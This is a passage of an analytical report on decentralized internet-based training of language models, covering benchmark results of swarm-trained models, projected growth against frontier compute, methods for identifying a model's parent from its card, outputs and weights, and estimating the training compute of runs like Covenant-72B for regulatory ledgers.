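Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, and most of the gaps are small. Lidin and colleagues suspect that the remaining differences come from the training data and recipe, not from the slow connections. That is plausible, but the three models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show it. Results are also mixed after fine-tuning. Covenant-72B's chat version scores 64.7% on following instructions, against 45.5% for K2's chat version and 40.7% for LLaMA's. On grade-school math, it scores 63.9% to K2's 79.0%.

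These baselines were already old when the comparison was made, since LLaMA 2 came out in 2023 and K2 in 2024. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes Covenant-72B as a standard model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but is perhaps "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Comparing it with models of similar size and compute is the right way to check whether decentralized training damages a model, and any damage here seems modest. But someone who wanted a capable open model in March 2026 could download DeepSeek-R1, which took about eight times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B.

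### Runs that continued a released model

After Consilience, Nous Research fine-tuned Seed-OSS-36B, a model that ByteDance had already pretrained. Nous considered it better than the Llama models at reasoning and using tools, and small enough to run on a personal computer. The result, Hermes 4.3, was Nous's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche.

Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* directly compares internet training with centralized training. The company trained the model twice with the same recipe, once centrally and once on 24 Psyche nodes in data centers connected over the open internet. The Psyche run averaged 144,000 tokens per second. Its nodes exchanged data while they computed, so the run was effectively as fast as centralized training. The Psyche version also scored higher than the centralized version on a set of benchmarks.

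This comparison does not show that swarms train better models, because it covers only one pair of runs, and they used different optimizers. The central run used AdamW, the usual choice, and the Psyche run used DisTrO. The company was also testing its own product, though it released the centrally trained version and the evaluation results so others can check the comparison. The announcement gives the run's size only as twice that of Hermes 4, without a token count, so a ledger could include its speed but not its total.

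More than 800 nodes contributed to INTELLECT-2, which continued training QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thought that INTELLECT-2's success would pave the way for larger decentralized reinforcement-learning runs, but Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, centrally. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes a more recent project, in which a "swarm" of more than 2,000 agents rewrote the company's coding tool over two weeks. These agents were copies of a finished model running on the company's hosted infrastructure, and they were not training a new one.

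Continuing to train released models has been harder with swarms of single gaming GPUs. Pluralis's earlier compression method, Protocol Models, has to be part of the model from the start of training, so it is difficult to apply to a model that someone else has already trained. Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) propose a method that avoids this problem in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*. Peers in the network send a random sample of the activations, as little as 5%, while a smaller group occasionally runs complete passes to help correct the errors. The researchers expect this to work for continued training, where the weights change slowly, but not for training from scratch.

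Over connections of about 200 Mbps, the method increased throughput more than 40-fold, and the models matched those trained without compression. That gain is relative to the same swarm sending everything uncompressed, which is extremely slow, so it doesn't mean the swarm came close to the speed of a data center. But the method does make continued training feasible for people who can't fit a whole model on their hardware.

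### Runs since March 2026

Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3 of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency. After the company coordinating the run left in April 2026, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic. In TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, Steeves promised a one-billion-parameter model in a week, a 30-billion-parameter model in a month, and then a trillion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz expected the trillion-parameter run in mid-to-late May.

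That schedule was very ambitious. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on as much text as Covenant-72B used would take 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or more than two and a half years at Covenant-72B's full speed. Finishing in a month would take about 30 times as much hardware. A mixture-of-experts model would need less. There is no sign that the trillion-parameter run was completed. TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* described a smaller plan, for a model with 24 billion parameters, and in August the subnet released one with 8.6 billion.

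Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes that model, which came from a contest instead of a shared training run. Contestants downloaded the current best model, the "king", trained it further however they liked and submitted the result. An evaluator tested the submission and the king on the same passages, and the submission became the new king if it predicted the text better by a set margin. In 70 days, the contest held 2,163 of these comparisons and produced 203 new kings. The contestants never had to exchange gradients, so they didn't need the low-communication methods.

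Teutonic-I has about an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B but averages 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, against 57.6% for the larger model. Nobody has independently reproduced these scores. The model card omits the training datasets and whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions, which could have inflated the results. It also omits the compute used. Each contestant chose their own hardware and training time, and nearly 2,000 challenges failed, so the contest could have used much more compute than the model's size suggests.

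Pluralis has continued to train models from scratch. Its *What is Agora?* lists a 7.5-billion-parameter run in September 2025, Pluralis-8B in May 2026 and a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026. The last was a systems test on 62.4 billion tokens, or only about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Pluralis-8B used the most compute of the three. It was trained on 500 billion tokens according to the technical report, *Agora* (2026), or 531.8 billion according to the company's list.

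According to *Agora*, 330 contributor nodes took part in Pluralis-8B, most of them consumer GPUs. A snapshot of the project's live dashboard, Pluralis' *Agora*, shows 61 nodes, with Pluralis operating 92% of the computing power. The snapshot has no benchmark results, so it seems to be from early in the run, and the share may have changed later. Both descriptions can be true, because a few data-center machines can do more work than hundreds of gaming cards. The swarm processed 37% fewer tokens than a data center with the same theoretical computing power would have.

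Orion-100B has the most parameters of any model in the table. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet to date, though Covenant-72B used more than 700 times as much compute. The company Macrocosmos split the model across rented A100 chips in five US data centers, processed about 9,000 tokens per second for two days, and stopped to save money. The training is distributed but not yet decentralized, because Macrocosmos plans to admit outside contributors only later.

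Cruz argues that Orion-100B's approach makes it cheaper to join a run. A Covenant-72B peer needs eight B200 chips, which together rent for about $50 an hour, while an Orion-100B peer needs a single chip for $1.25 an hour. But the price per FLOP is nearly the same. All 48 of Orion-100B's chips cost $60 an hour and average about 4.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, allowing for synchronization, while one Covenant-72B peer performs about 4.1 × 10^15 FLOP per second for $50 an hour.

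The newest swarms are far smaller. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* offers volunteers an untrained model with about 657 million parameters. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* reports that Steeves set up a three-billion-parameter run across 128 strangers' machines in five minutes. If starting a run is becoming that easy, anyone tracking runs can expect many small ones as well as the occasional large one.

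### Whether swarms could catch up with the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would close around the middle of 2031.

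Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be an obstacle. INTELLECT-1 exchanged 8-bit values every 100 steps. Using four bits and sending only a quarter of the values would make each message an eighth of the size, so the same connections could handle a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the amount of text along with the model, so training compute could rise 64-fold. Exchanging data while the chips compute might add another factor of four. Nobody has tested all these techniques together at such a scale, and some of them make the model slightly worse.

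Finding enough hardware is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, while the largest data centers had about 300,000 each. Many of the chips outside those data centers may sit idle for long periods, but a swarm could get access to only some of them.

To estimate how large internet training runs could become, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pooled many people's computing power. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could build a one-gigawatt AI data center that trains models with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The Bitcoin comparison is based on money because Bitcoin mining chips can't train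 language models, and it assumes that an internet training project could reward its participants as well as Bitcoin does.

Epoch AI concluded that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough to sustain the recent growth for three to six years. It expected them to keep growing but not to reach the frontier this decade. It also thought the largest AI companies had little reason to train this way, since they can afford more efficient data centers.

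Epoch AI's estimate of the effective speed of the network training Covenant-72B, 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, looks too high. The run's published settings imply at most 8.1 × 10^16, less than a tenth of that. Epoch AI's growth range also fits the lower figure, since Folding@home's peak is 30 times the lower figure but less than three times the higher one. At the lower speed, a frontier data center is about 3,700 times faster than the network, rather than about 300 times.

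The 20-fold growth doesn't seem to have continued in 2026 either. It would have required a run of about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 times Consilience's compute. Covenant-72B reached only 1.7 times Consilience's total, and the later runs with published token counts were all much smaller. Teutonic-I's compute is unknown because its contestants didn't report it. One slow year also doesn't prove much when the trend depends on a handful of projects. But if frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between frontier and decentralized training grew about threefold, while 20-fold growth would have cut it to a quarter.

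Swarms haven't attracted much of the computing capacity they could draw on, and a global chip shortage probably isn't the reason. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to two million H100s, about an eighth of the stock that Epoch AI had counted in December 2025.

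A decentralized run can exceed a compute cap without catching up with the frontier. At full strength, Covenant-72B's swarm would pass 10^24 FLOP in under five months, and a swarm as fast as Folding@home would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in seven weeks. Epoch AI similarly argues that rules relying on training happening in large data centers can't reach models a swarm can train.

### How long a swarm needs to add compute

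Dividing the compute to be added by the swarm's speed gives the time it needs. At Hermes 4.3's speed, adding 10^23 FLOP works out like this:

6 × (36 × 10^9) × 144,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^23 ÷ (3.1 × 10^16) ≈ 3.2 million seconds ≈ 37 days

This is about twice as fast as the sixteen H100s in Scher and colleagues' example. The amount of training is also large, since a 36-billion-parameter model would have to process about 460 billion tokens to use that much compute. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. Covenant-72B's fine-tuning on 14.8 billion tokens used about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which Hermes 4.3's swarm would complete in two and a half days.

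Another useful target is a third of the base model's original compute. The European Commission uses that share as a guide to when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider with legal duties of their own. To calculate it, the base model needs a published size and token count. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives both for an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. It was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. With the 13 billion active parameters as N:

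6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.33 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of this is 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 164 days at Hermes 4.3's speed. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi S 30B-A3B* (2026) describes a smaller German model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token and was trained on 27 trillion tokens. A third of its compute is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take the same swarm 60 days. DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of which would take the swarm about 16 months.

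The next table varies the swarm's speed. For Pluralis-8B it uses the average over the run's 40 days.

| Speed, in FLOP per second | Time to add 10^23 FLOP | Time to add a third of Soofi S | Time to add a third of Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, 7.5 × 10^15 | 155 days | 251 days | 685 days |
| Hermes 4.3, 3.1 × 10^16 | 37 days | 60 days | 164 days |
| Covenant-72B with 20 peers, 8.1 × 10^16 | 14 days | 23 days | 63 days |
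| Folding@home's peak, 2.4 × 10^18 | 11 hours | 19 hours | 2 days |

These times optimistically assume that a swarm is equally fast with any model. Trinity Large uses little compute per token, but a peer with a full copy still has to store all 400 billion parameters. With the optimizer's data, they take up 4.8 terabytes, more than five times what Covenant-72B needs. Most swarms would have to split the model across peers, and sending activations between them could slow training considerably. Soofi S would be much easier to handle because it needs 360 gigabytes.

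A swarm can also recruit more peers. To add a third of Trinity Large's compute in 30 days, Hermes 4.3's swarm would need to grow from 24 nodes to about 130, if the new nodes were as fast as the existing ones. The FLOP total would rise as planned, but the model would improve slightly less than expected from that total because more copies of it would be in training.

The cost is moderate by the standards of AI companies. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour, adding 10^23 FLOP with peers like those that trained Covenant-72B would cost about $340,000, or $17,000 for each of 20 peers. A third of Trinity Large's compute would cost about $1.5 million.

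## Finding the run and the model it started from

A ledger keeper has to know that a run exists before measuring it. A permissionless swarm is easy to find because its organizers want people to find it. A run inside a closed group may be discovered only if its model appears. The keeper then has to use the finished weights to identify the model the run started from. Statistical tests are good at finding a model's relatives, but less good at identifying which relative is the parent.

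### Runs that recruit in public

A swarm that relies on strangers has to tell them what it is training, what hardware they need and where to get the current weights. Templar did all of this openly for Covenant-72B. A regulator can see any notice that can reach an unknown owner of eight B200 chips. Looking for such notices is less likely to find a swarm whose members already know each other. Hermes 4.3 ran on only 24 nodes, and a group that small may not need to recruit publicly.

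An announced run can leave several kinds of public record:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The planned model, its size and the start date | Whether the run went as planned |
| Project dashboard | The number of peers and their speed, as the organizers report them | Whether the figures are right |
| Blockchain entries | Which accounts took part, and when | Who owns the accounts and what their machines computed |
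| Shared storage | The updates that peers sent | How much training went into each update |
| Published checkpoints | The weights at several points in the run | What happened between those points |
| Model card | The developer's description of the model and its parent | Whether the description is true |

Blockchain entries may cover very little of the training itself. For Hermes 4.3, a program on the Solana blockchain tracked the state of the run, and anyone can look up its transactions. But Nous Research explains that the gradients traveled over a separate peer-to-peer network, so the blockchain only records how the nodes coordinated.

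Covenant-72B left more public records. Each peer set up a storage bucket (a folder on a cloud service) and posted its location and a read key on the Bittensor blockchain so that others could download its pseudo-gradients. An outsider with a checkpoint, the pseudo-gradients that peers sent after it, and the validator's choice among them could repeat SparseLoCo's outer step round by round and check whether it leads to the next checkpoint. A match would link those pseudo-gradients to the published model. This works only while the buckets stay online, and it wouldn't reveal the number of tokens, which Templar itself could only estimate.

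Checkpoints are the most useful of these records for identifying the parent model. An early checkpoint is the best one to compare with a suspected base model because training has had little time to change the starting weights.

### Runs that nobody announces

Kryś and colleagues consider how governments could detect a developer who splits a training run among several cloud providers. The same methods could reveal a swarm on rented chips. Customer checks would identify who is renting large amounts of computing power, and workload monitoring could show that a job looks like training. Data on how much traffic a group of machines sends, and to which addresses, could link hardware in different places to the same run.

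The providers would have to share information to recognize the whole run. Customer checks also miss hardware that peers own, unless a government keeps a registry of chips.

Infrequent synchronization makes traffic data less informative. INTELLECT-1's peers exchanged updates roughly 31 times a day, a hundredth as often as ordinary data parallelism would have required. This leaves an observer far fewer events to match between sites, and an occasional large transfer is less distinctive than a constant stream. Kryś and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up.

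Detecting a training run might show only that someone is training a model, not which model. Identifying the model it started from usually requires the finished weights, or at least access to the finished model's answers. Cursor had already launched Composer 2 when outsiders connected it to Kimi K2.5.

### What the model card declares

The developer's own statement is the easiest evidence to get. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, lets developers name a parent model in an optional field called "base_model", which nobody verifies. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, count 2.9 million model repositories on the site and cite a finding that over 60% of models document no parent. Some of those models have no parent, but many pages contain little information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 67% of models had a model card and that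 the median card was 238 words long.

Even a completed field can leave out an intermediate model, as it does in the Hermes 4.3 family. The first link is clear, since Nous Research names ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Base as the parent of Hermes 4.3. The hosting company FriendliAI shows the same lineage on its page for the official release, *Hermes 4.3 36B*.

The lineage is less clear for copies and modified versions of Hermes 4.3. A user called genevaquant uploaded what appears to be a plain copy, with Nous's description. Hugging Face lists its base model as Seed-OSS-36B-Base, and Hermes 4.3 doesn't appear in the tree. Another user uploaded a "decensored" version, made with a tool called Heretic to refuse fewer requests. The text on its page lists Hermes 4.3 as the original, but the base_model field again lists Seed-OSS-36B-Base.

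Both users probably copied Nous's model card, including the field that names ByteDance's model as the base. That field is correct for Hermes 4.3, but it leaves Hermes 4.3 out of the history of any model made from it. A ledger built from this field would show three separate fine-tunes of ByteDance's model. It might count the Hermes 4.3 training three times, or leave it out of the totals for the two later models.

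Two pages are too few to show how common this mistake is, but they are a good reason to read the text as well as the metadata. A note about licenses on one upload to Ollama, a platform for running models on personal computers, gives the whole chain from ByteDance's model to Hermes 4.3, then to a compressed build by HammerAI, and then to the upload itself.

### Matching architecture and tokenizer

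If the model card is missing or doubtful, investigators can check the model's configuration files, which show the number and size of its layers and the tokenizer it uses to divide text into tokens. A match with a known open-weight model is a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence that the run started from that model.

The swarm trained Covenant-72B from scratch, for example, even though the model has the same number of layers (80) and the same width (8,192) as LLaMA-2-70B, and Lidin and colleagues describe its architecture as LLaMA-style. The tokenizer helps distinguish the two models, because Covenant-72B's vocabulary has 262,144 entries and LLaMA 2's has 32,000. But developers can reuse a tokenizer as easily as an architecture.

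Models with the same architecture aren't necessarily related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, and only 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related. Related models can also have different shapes. For example, Meta made the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by cutting down the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

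### Comparing outputs

When a model is available only through an online service, its answers may be the only evidence of which model it started from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, 2025) compare how two models continue the same text. They conclude that one derives from the other if the two agree significantly more than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters, 90–95% of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80–90% of the derived models.

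Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran the same test on a newer collection. The test found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

However, a model's answers depend on its training data as well as the model it started from. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' most likely words in response to 250 fixed questions. Models trained independently on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, while fine-tunes of the same base model scored 0.39. Correcting for vocabulary narrows the gap to 0.35 against 0.33. Two unrelated swarms that train on the same public dataset could therefore produce models that look closely related.

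### Comparing weights

Weights are better evidence because training from scratch starts with random weights. There is no reason to expect two models with different random starts to resemble each other unit by unit, even if they learn from the same text. Continued training changes the base model's weights but usually leaves much of their original pattern in place.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a test with exact probabilities:

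1. Take the same layer from both models and pair each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other.
2. Check how closely the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on.
3. Calculate how likely such close agreement would be if the models were independent.
4. Combine the results from all the layers.

The third step is possible because standard training treats all the units in a layer alike, so for independent models every order is equally likely. The chance that all the units line up is 1 in 120 with five units, and minuscule with the thousands in a real layer.

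The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 21 models. Developers had made one of the models, Llemma, by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the original amount. For models of the same size, this is also 37.5% of the original compute, slightly more than the one-third that the European Commission uses as a guide. A second version of the test can handle different architectures and deliberately altered weights, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

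*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested heavier modification on 60 related pairs of models, ten for each of six kinds of change, including continued pretraining, reinforcement learning and the removal of parts of the model. Its method first corrects for reordering, using the numbers that represent each token, and then compares matrices from the attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to one another). The method separated the related pairs perfectly from 90 unrelated ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, no unrelated pair scored above 1.5, while the 16 Llama 2 descendants in one comparison all scored above 96.

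The most heavily trained descendant was a coding model based on Qwen2.5-7B, with another 5.5 trillion tokens of training:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is more than twice the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training. Hermes 4.3's swarm would need about 12 weeks to add as much. A run can therefore go well past that limit while the model it started from remains recognizable.

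#### How far to trust a perfect score

Zeng and colleagues found no false matches among 90 unrelated pairs, but the true error rate could still be about 3%. The uncertainty is larger still because they formed all 90 pairs from just 20 models. Even a 0.1% error rate would produce about 2,900 false matches in a search of all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face. Zhu and colleagues' exact test is less exposed to this problem, because the probabilities it gave for related pairs were often too small for a standard 64-bit number to represent and would remain tiny after correcting for millions of comparisons.

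For most tests, it makes more sense to start from a short list of possible parent models. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares a model with 37 well-known base models. For a seven-billion-parameter model, it reads only 100–300 MB of the about 15 GB total and takes around two minutes. In their benchmark, which used eight possible parents, it identified the right parent for all 13 models they scored and found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs.

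Whether two models appear related also depends heavily on the measure used. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier method that compares the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. At its usual cutoff, the method classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related. Models trained on similar text tend to develop similar internal representations, even when they have no common ancestor. Tang and colleagues' method instead tracks how the activity changes from one layer to the next, and it correctly classified those 672 pairs and 98 related ones.

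The evidence was less decisive in a 2025 public dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), an anonymous group's analysis, found a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the attention weights of Huawei's model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that Huawei's model appeared to derive from Alibaba's. Unrelated models usually score about 0.3 to 0.7, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, who also report that Huawei denied the claim. When Zeng and colleagues tested this measure with a cutoff that allowed 1% false alarms, it identified only 75% of related pairs. The correlation is suspicious, but it would be weak grounds for recording Qwen as the parent in a ledger.

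### Parent, child or sibling

Most similarity scores are the same in both directions, so they can link Hermes 4.3 to its decensored version without showing which came first. Li and colleagues determine the direction using a third model from the same family.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, both 0 in the parent. Training moves one child to (1, 0) and the other to (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0 (identical directions would have a similarity of 1). From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to its sibling is (−1, 1). Their cosine similarity is about 0.71, because both directions include undoing the first child's training. The parent is therefore probably the model from which the directions to the other two have the lowest cosine similarity.

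Real models follow the same pattern. Across 176 language models from 16 families, the average score was 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child. The method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions with one additional relative, and in 99.4% when averaging over all available relatives. But both accuracy figures assume that one of the two models is the other's parent. Telling parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

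The method is less certain for a family like Hermes 4.3's for two reasons. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from what developers had declared on Hugging Face, so some of those answers could be wrong if a developer left out a generation. The signal also weakens when a child has changed much less than the third model used for comparison, so a light edit such as the decensored Hermes 4.3 could be a hard case.

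Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover a whole family tree of models without access to the weights. They measure the probability that each model assigns to examples from the training data. Fine-tuning raises that probability, and later generations tend to inherit the increase. In 25 trees they built for the purpose, most with seven models, the method identified 74% of parents correctly, compared with about 17% by chance. The method requires knowing which tasks the developers trained on, and it assumes that every model in the tree is available and has only one parent.

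### Where the family tree breaks

Merging gives a model more than one parent. Developers can combine the weights of several fine-tunes, often with a weighted average, to get a new model with almost no additional training. If the merged models share a base, the ledger also has to count that base only once. Averaging inside a swarm doesn't create multiple parents, because all the peers start each round from the same weights.

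Bin Adil and Aamir's method can sometimes recover the proportions in which models were merged. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, and the published proportions are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the method requires the right list of candidate models. In another case, the list included a model's grandparents but not its parent, and the method gave one grandparent a share of 0.44.

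Added layers can also hide a relationship. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers because its developers expanded a 32-layer model. This is a limitation of the tool more than of weight tests in general. Zhu and colleagues' method can compare individual layers across models of different depths, and they used it to identify which layers of the larger Llama had gone into the smaller one.

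Distillation is a more fundamental problem. A "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's answers can gain abilities from the teacher without inheriting any of its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no comparison of weights can detect this, and Zhu and colleagues define the teacher and student as independent. DeepSeek made its R1 distillations by training smaller open models on R1's answers. *TokenPrint* ranked the correct base model first or second for all five distillations it examined, but a ledger keeper can't learn from the base model that 4 × 10^24 FLOP went into the teacher.

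Missing versions cause a less noticeable error. If some of the 203 winning versions from the Teutonic-I contest disappear, a weight test can still correctly connect the final model to the nearest surviving version, but that single link in the tree would then represent training by several different people.

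## Measuring the compute that went in

The ledger records the parent model and then the amount of compute used. For a swarm, that amount can only be estimated, using the finished model, the protocol's records of accepted work, or the hardware and its running time.

| Evidence | What the estimate needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model (6ND) | Parameter count and number of training tokens | Updates that never entered the model, and text that peers generated for reinforcement learning |
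| The protocol's records | Number of rounds, accepted peers per round and work per peer | Peers that did more or less than their assignment, and training outside the swarm |
| The hardware | Number and type of chips, hours of use, and the share of peak speed they reached | Whether the work ended up in the model |

*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses checking a developer's declared compute by seeing whether different methods agree. This works best when the methods use separate information, but in a swarm they often rely on some of the same information.

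### Covenant-72B measured three ways

Lidin and colleagues published enough detail about Covenant-72B to try all three methods. They don't report a total in FLOP, so the totals below are calculated from their published settings.

Training compute can be estimated from the model as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With 72.7 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, this gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone can check the parameter count in the published weights, but the token count is an estimate. Templar explains that it can't measure exactly how much text peers process, because they send only pseudo-gradients and can speed up their own code. It multiplies the number of peers by the target batch size, inner steps and passage length, then corrects for failed uploads. Because D comes from the protocol's records, agreement between 6ND and an estimate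 based on those records would prove very little.

The formula also leaves out the part of the attention layers' work that grows with the length of a passage. For Covenant-72B's 2,048-token passages, that part is about 2% of the total. The share could be much larger for Hermes 4.3, which Nous Research trained with a context length of up to 512,000 tokens.

**From the protocol's records.** With full batches, each peer would process about 11.8 million tokens per round (30 × 192 × 2,048). The run lasted 6,190 rounds and accepted an average of 16.9 peers per round:

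(11.8 × 10^6) × 16.9 × 6,190 ≈ 1.23 × 10^12 tokens

6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (1.23 × 10^12) ≈ 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 12% more than the official token count implies. Templar's correction for failed uploads may explain the difference, but Templar doesn't say how large the correction is.

An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, so about 7.5 peers' updates per round never reached the model. If those peers processed as much text as the others, the swarm used about 1.4 times the compute behind the accepted updates. That is 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP based on the official token count, or 7.8 × 10^23 based on the settings. The true figure could be lower, because the validator rejects peers that appear to be copying, and copying takes hardly any compute.

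**From the hardware.** The European Commission's guidelines give this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters), L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is the share of that speed they reached. Each peer had at least eight B200 chips, so 16.9 peers had about 135. At 20 minutes of computing per round, 6,190 rounds take 7.43 million seconds, or 86 days. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so:

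135 × (7.43 × 10^6) × (2.25 × 10^15) × U ≈ 2.26 × 10^24 × U

The developers haven't published U, and the hardware estimate depends heavily on it. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. That value would give 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and put Covenant-72B over the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. At 30%, the total is 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Inferring U from the batch size gives 24%, but then the hardware estimate is no longer an independent check.

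The running time is also easy to get wrong. Counting all the time from launch to announcement would roughly double the compute estimate, because the training rounds took only about half of that time.

| Method | Assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Protocol records | 16.9 accepted peers, full batches | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| Protocol records | 24.4 submitting peers, full batches | 7.8 × 10^23 |
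| Hardware | 16.9 peers at 30% of peak speed | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Hardware | 16.9 peers at 50% of peak speed | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 24.4 peers at 50% of peak speed | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a reported figure of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the estimate can be between 3.4 × 10^23 and 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The protocol estimate falls within this range if it counts only accepted work, but not if it counts all submitted work.

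Epoch AI reports an "effective throughput" of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second for the same network, about 13 times what the settings imply for 16.9 peers. At that speed, the network would have performed 7 × 10^24 FLOP over the 91 days that the rounds took, including communication. The reported throughput is also about twice the *peak* 16-bit speed of 24.4 peers with eight B200s each.

Epoch AI's article doesn't define the term for this network. For the data center in the same comparison, it assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 30% of peak speed. The swarm's figure may be a peak speed. A B200 is rated twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and at the 8-bit rate, 25 peers with eight chips each would reach exactly 9 × 10^17. If this guess is right, Epoch AI compared a theoretical speed for the swarm with a realistic one for the data center. The Commission's guidelines count an 8-bit operation the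 same as a 16-bit one, so anyone who calculates compute from peak speeds has to know which kind of arithmetic the run used.

### Checking that peers did the work

Swarms check their peers, since many swarms pay for contributions. These checks were designed to decide whom to pay or whose work to use, and most don't produce a FLOP count.

#### Gauntlet

Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, tested on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The validator takes a peer's pseudo-gradient and measures how much it improves the shared model's predictions on a small sample of text:

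LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here L is the loss, θ is the shared model, Δ is the peer's pseudo-gradient, D is the sample of text (not the token count), and β sets the size of the trial step. If the loss is 2.500 before the step and 2.498 after it, the peer scores 0.002.

These scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator in the smaller run had time to test only five peers per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the peers tested in each round against each other and combines the rankings over time using a rating system for multiplayer games.

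It also assigns each peer its own text and compares the LossScore on that text with the score on other, randomly chosen text. An update should help most on the text that produced it, so a peer that copies someone else's update shouldn't show a consistent advantage on its own assignment. Checks that need less compute catch late or badly formatted updates and peers whose copy of the model has fallen behind.

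Extra work can raise a peer's rating. In a simulation, a peer that trained on 800,000 tokens per round clearly outranked one that trained on 400,000. But a rank doesn't show how much more text the better peer processed, and a peer can also improve its score by choosing better training settings. Even the raw score can't be converted to FLOP at a fixed rate, because the same amount of computation lowers the loss more early in a run than near the end.

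In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each peer's default workload was about 400,000 tokens per round, though peers had time to process more. At the default rate, 15 accepted peers would have processed about 120 billion tokens over 20,000 rounds. Lidin and colleagues say they couldn't measure the actual total and give a range of 100 to 200 billion, so the compute is uncertain by a factor of two even though the validator scored peers throughout the run.

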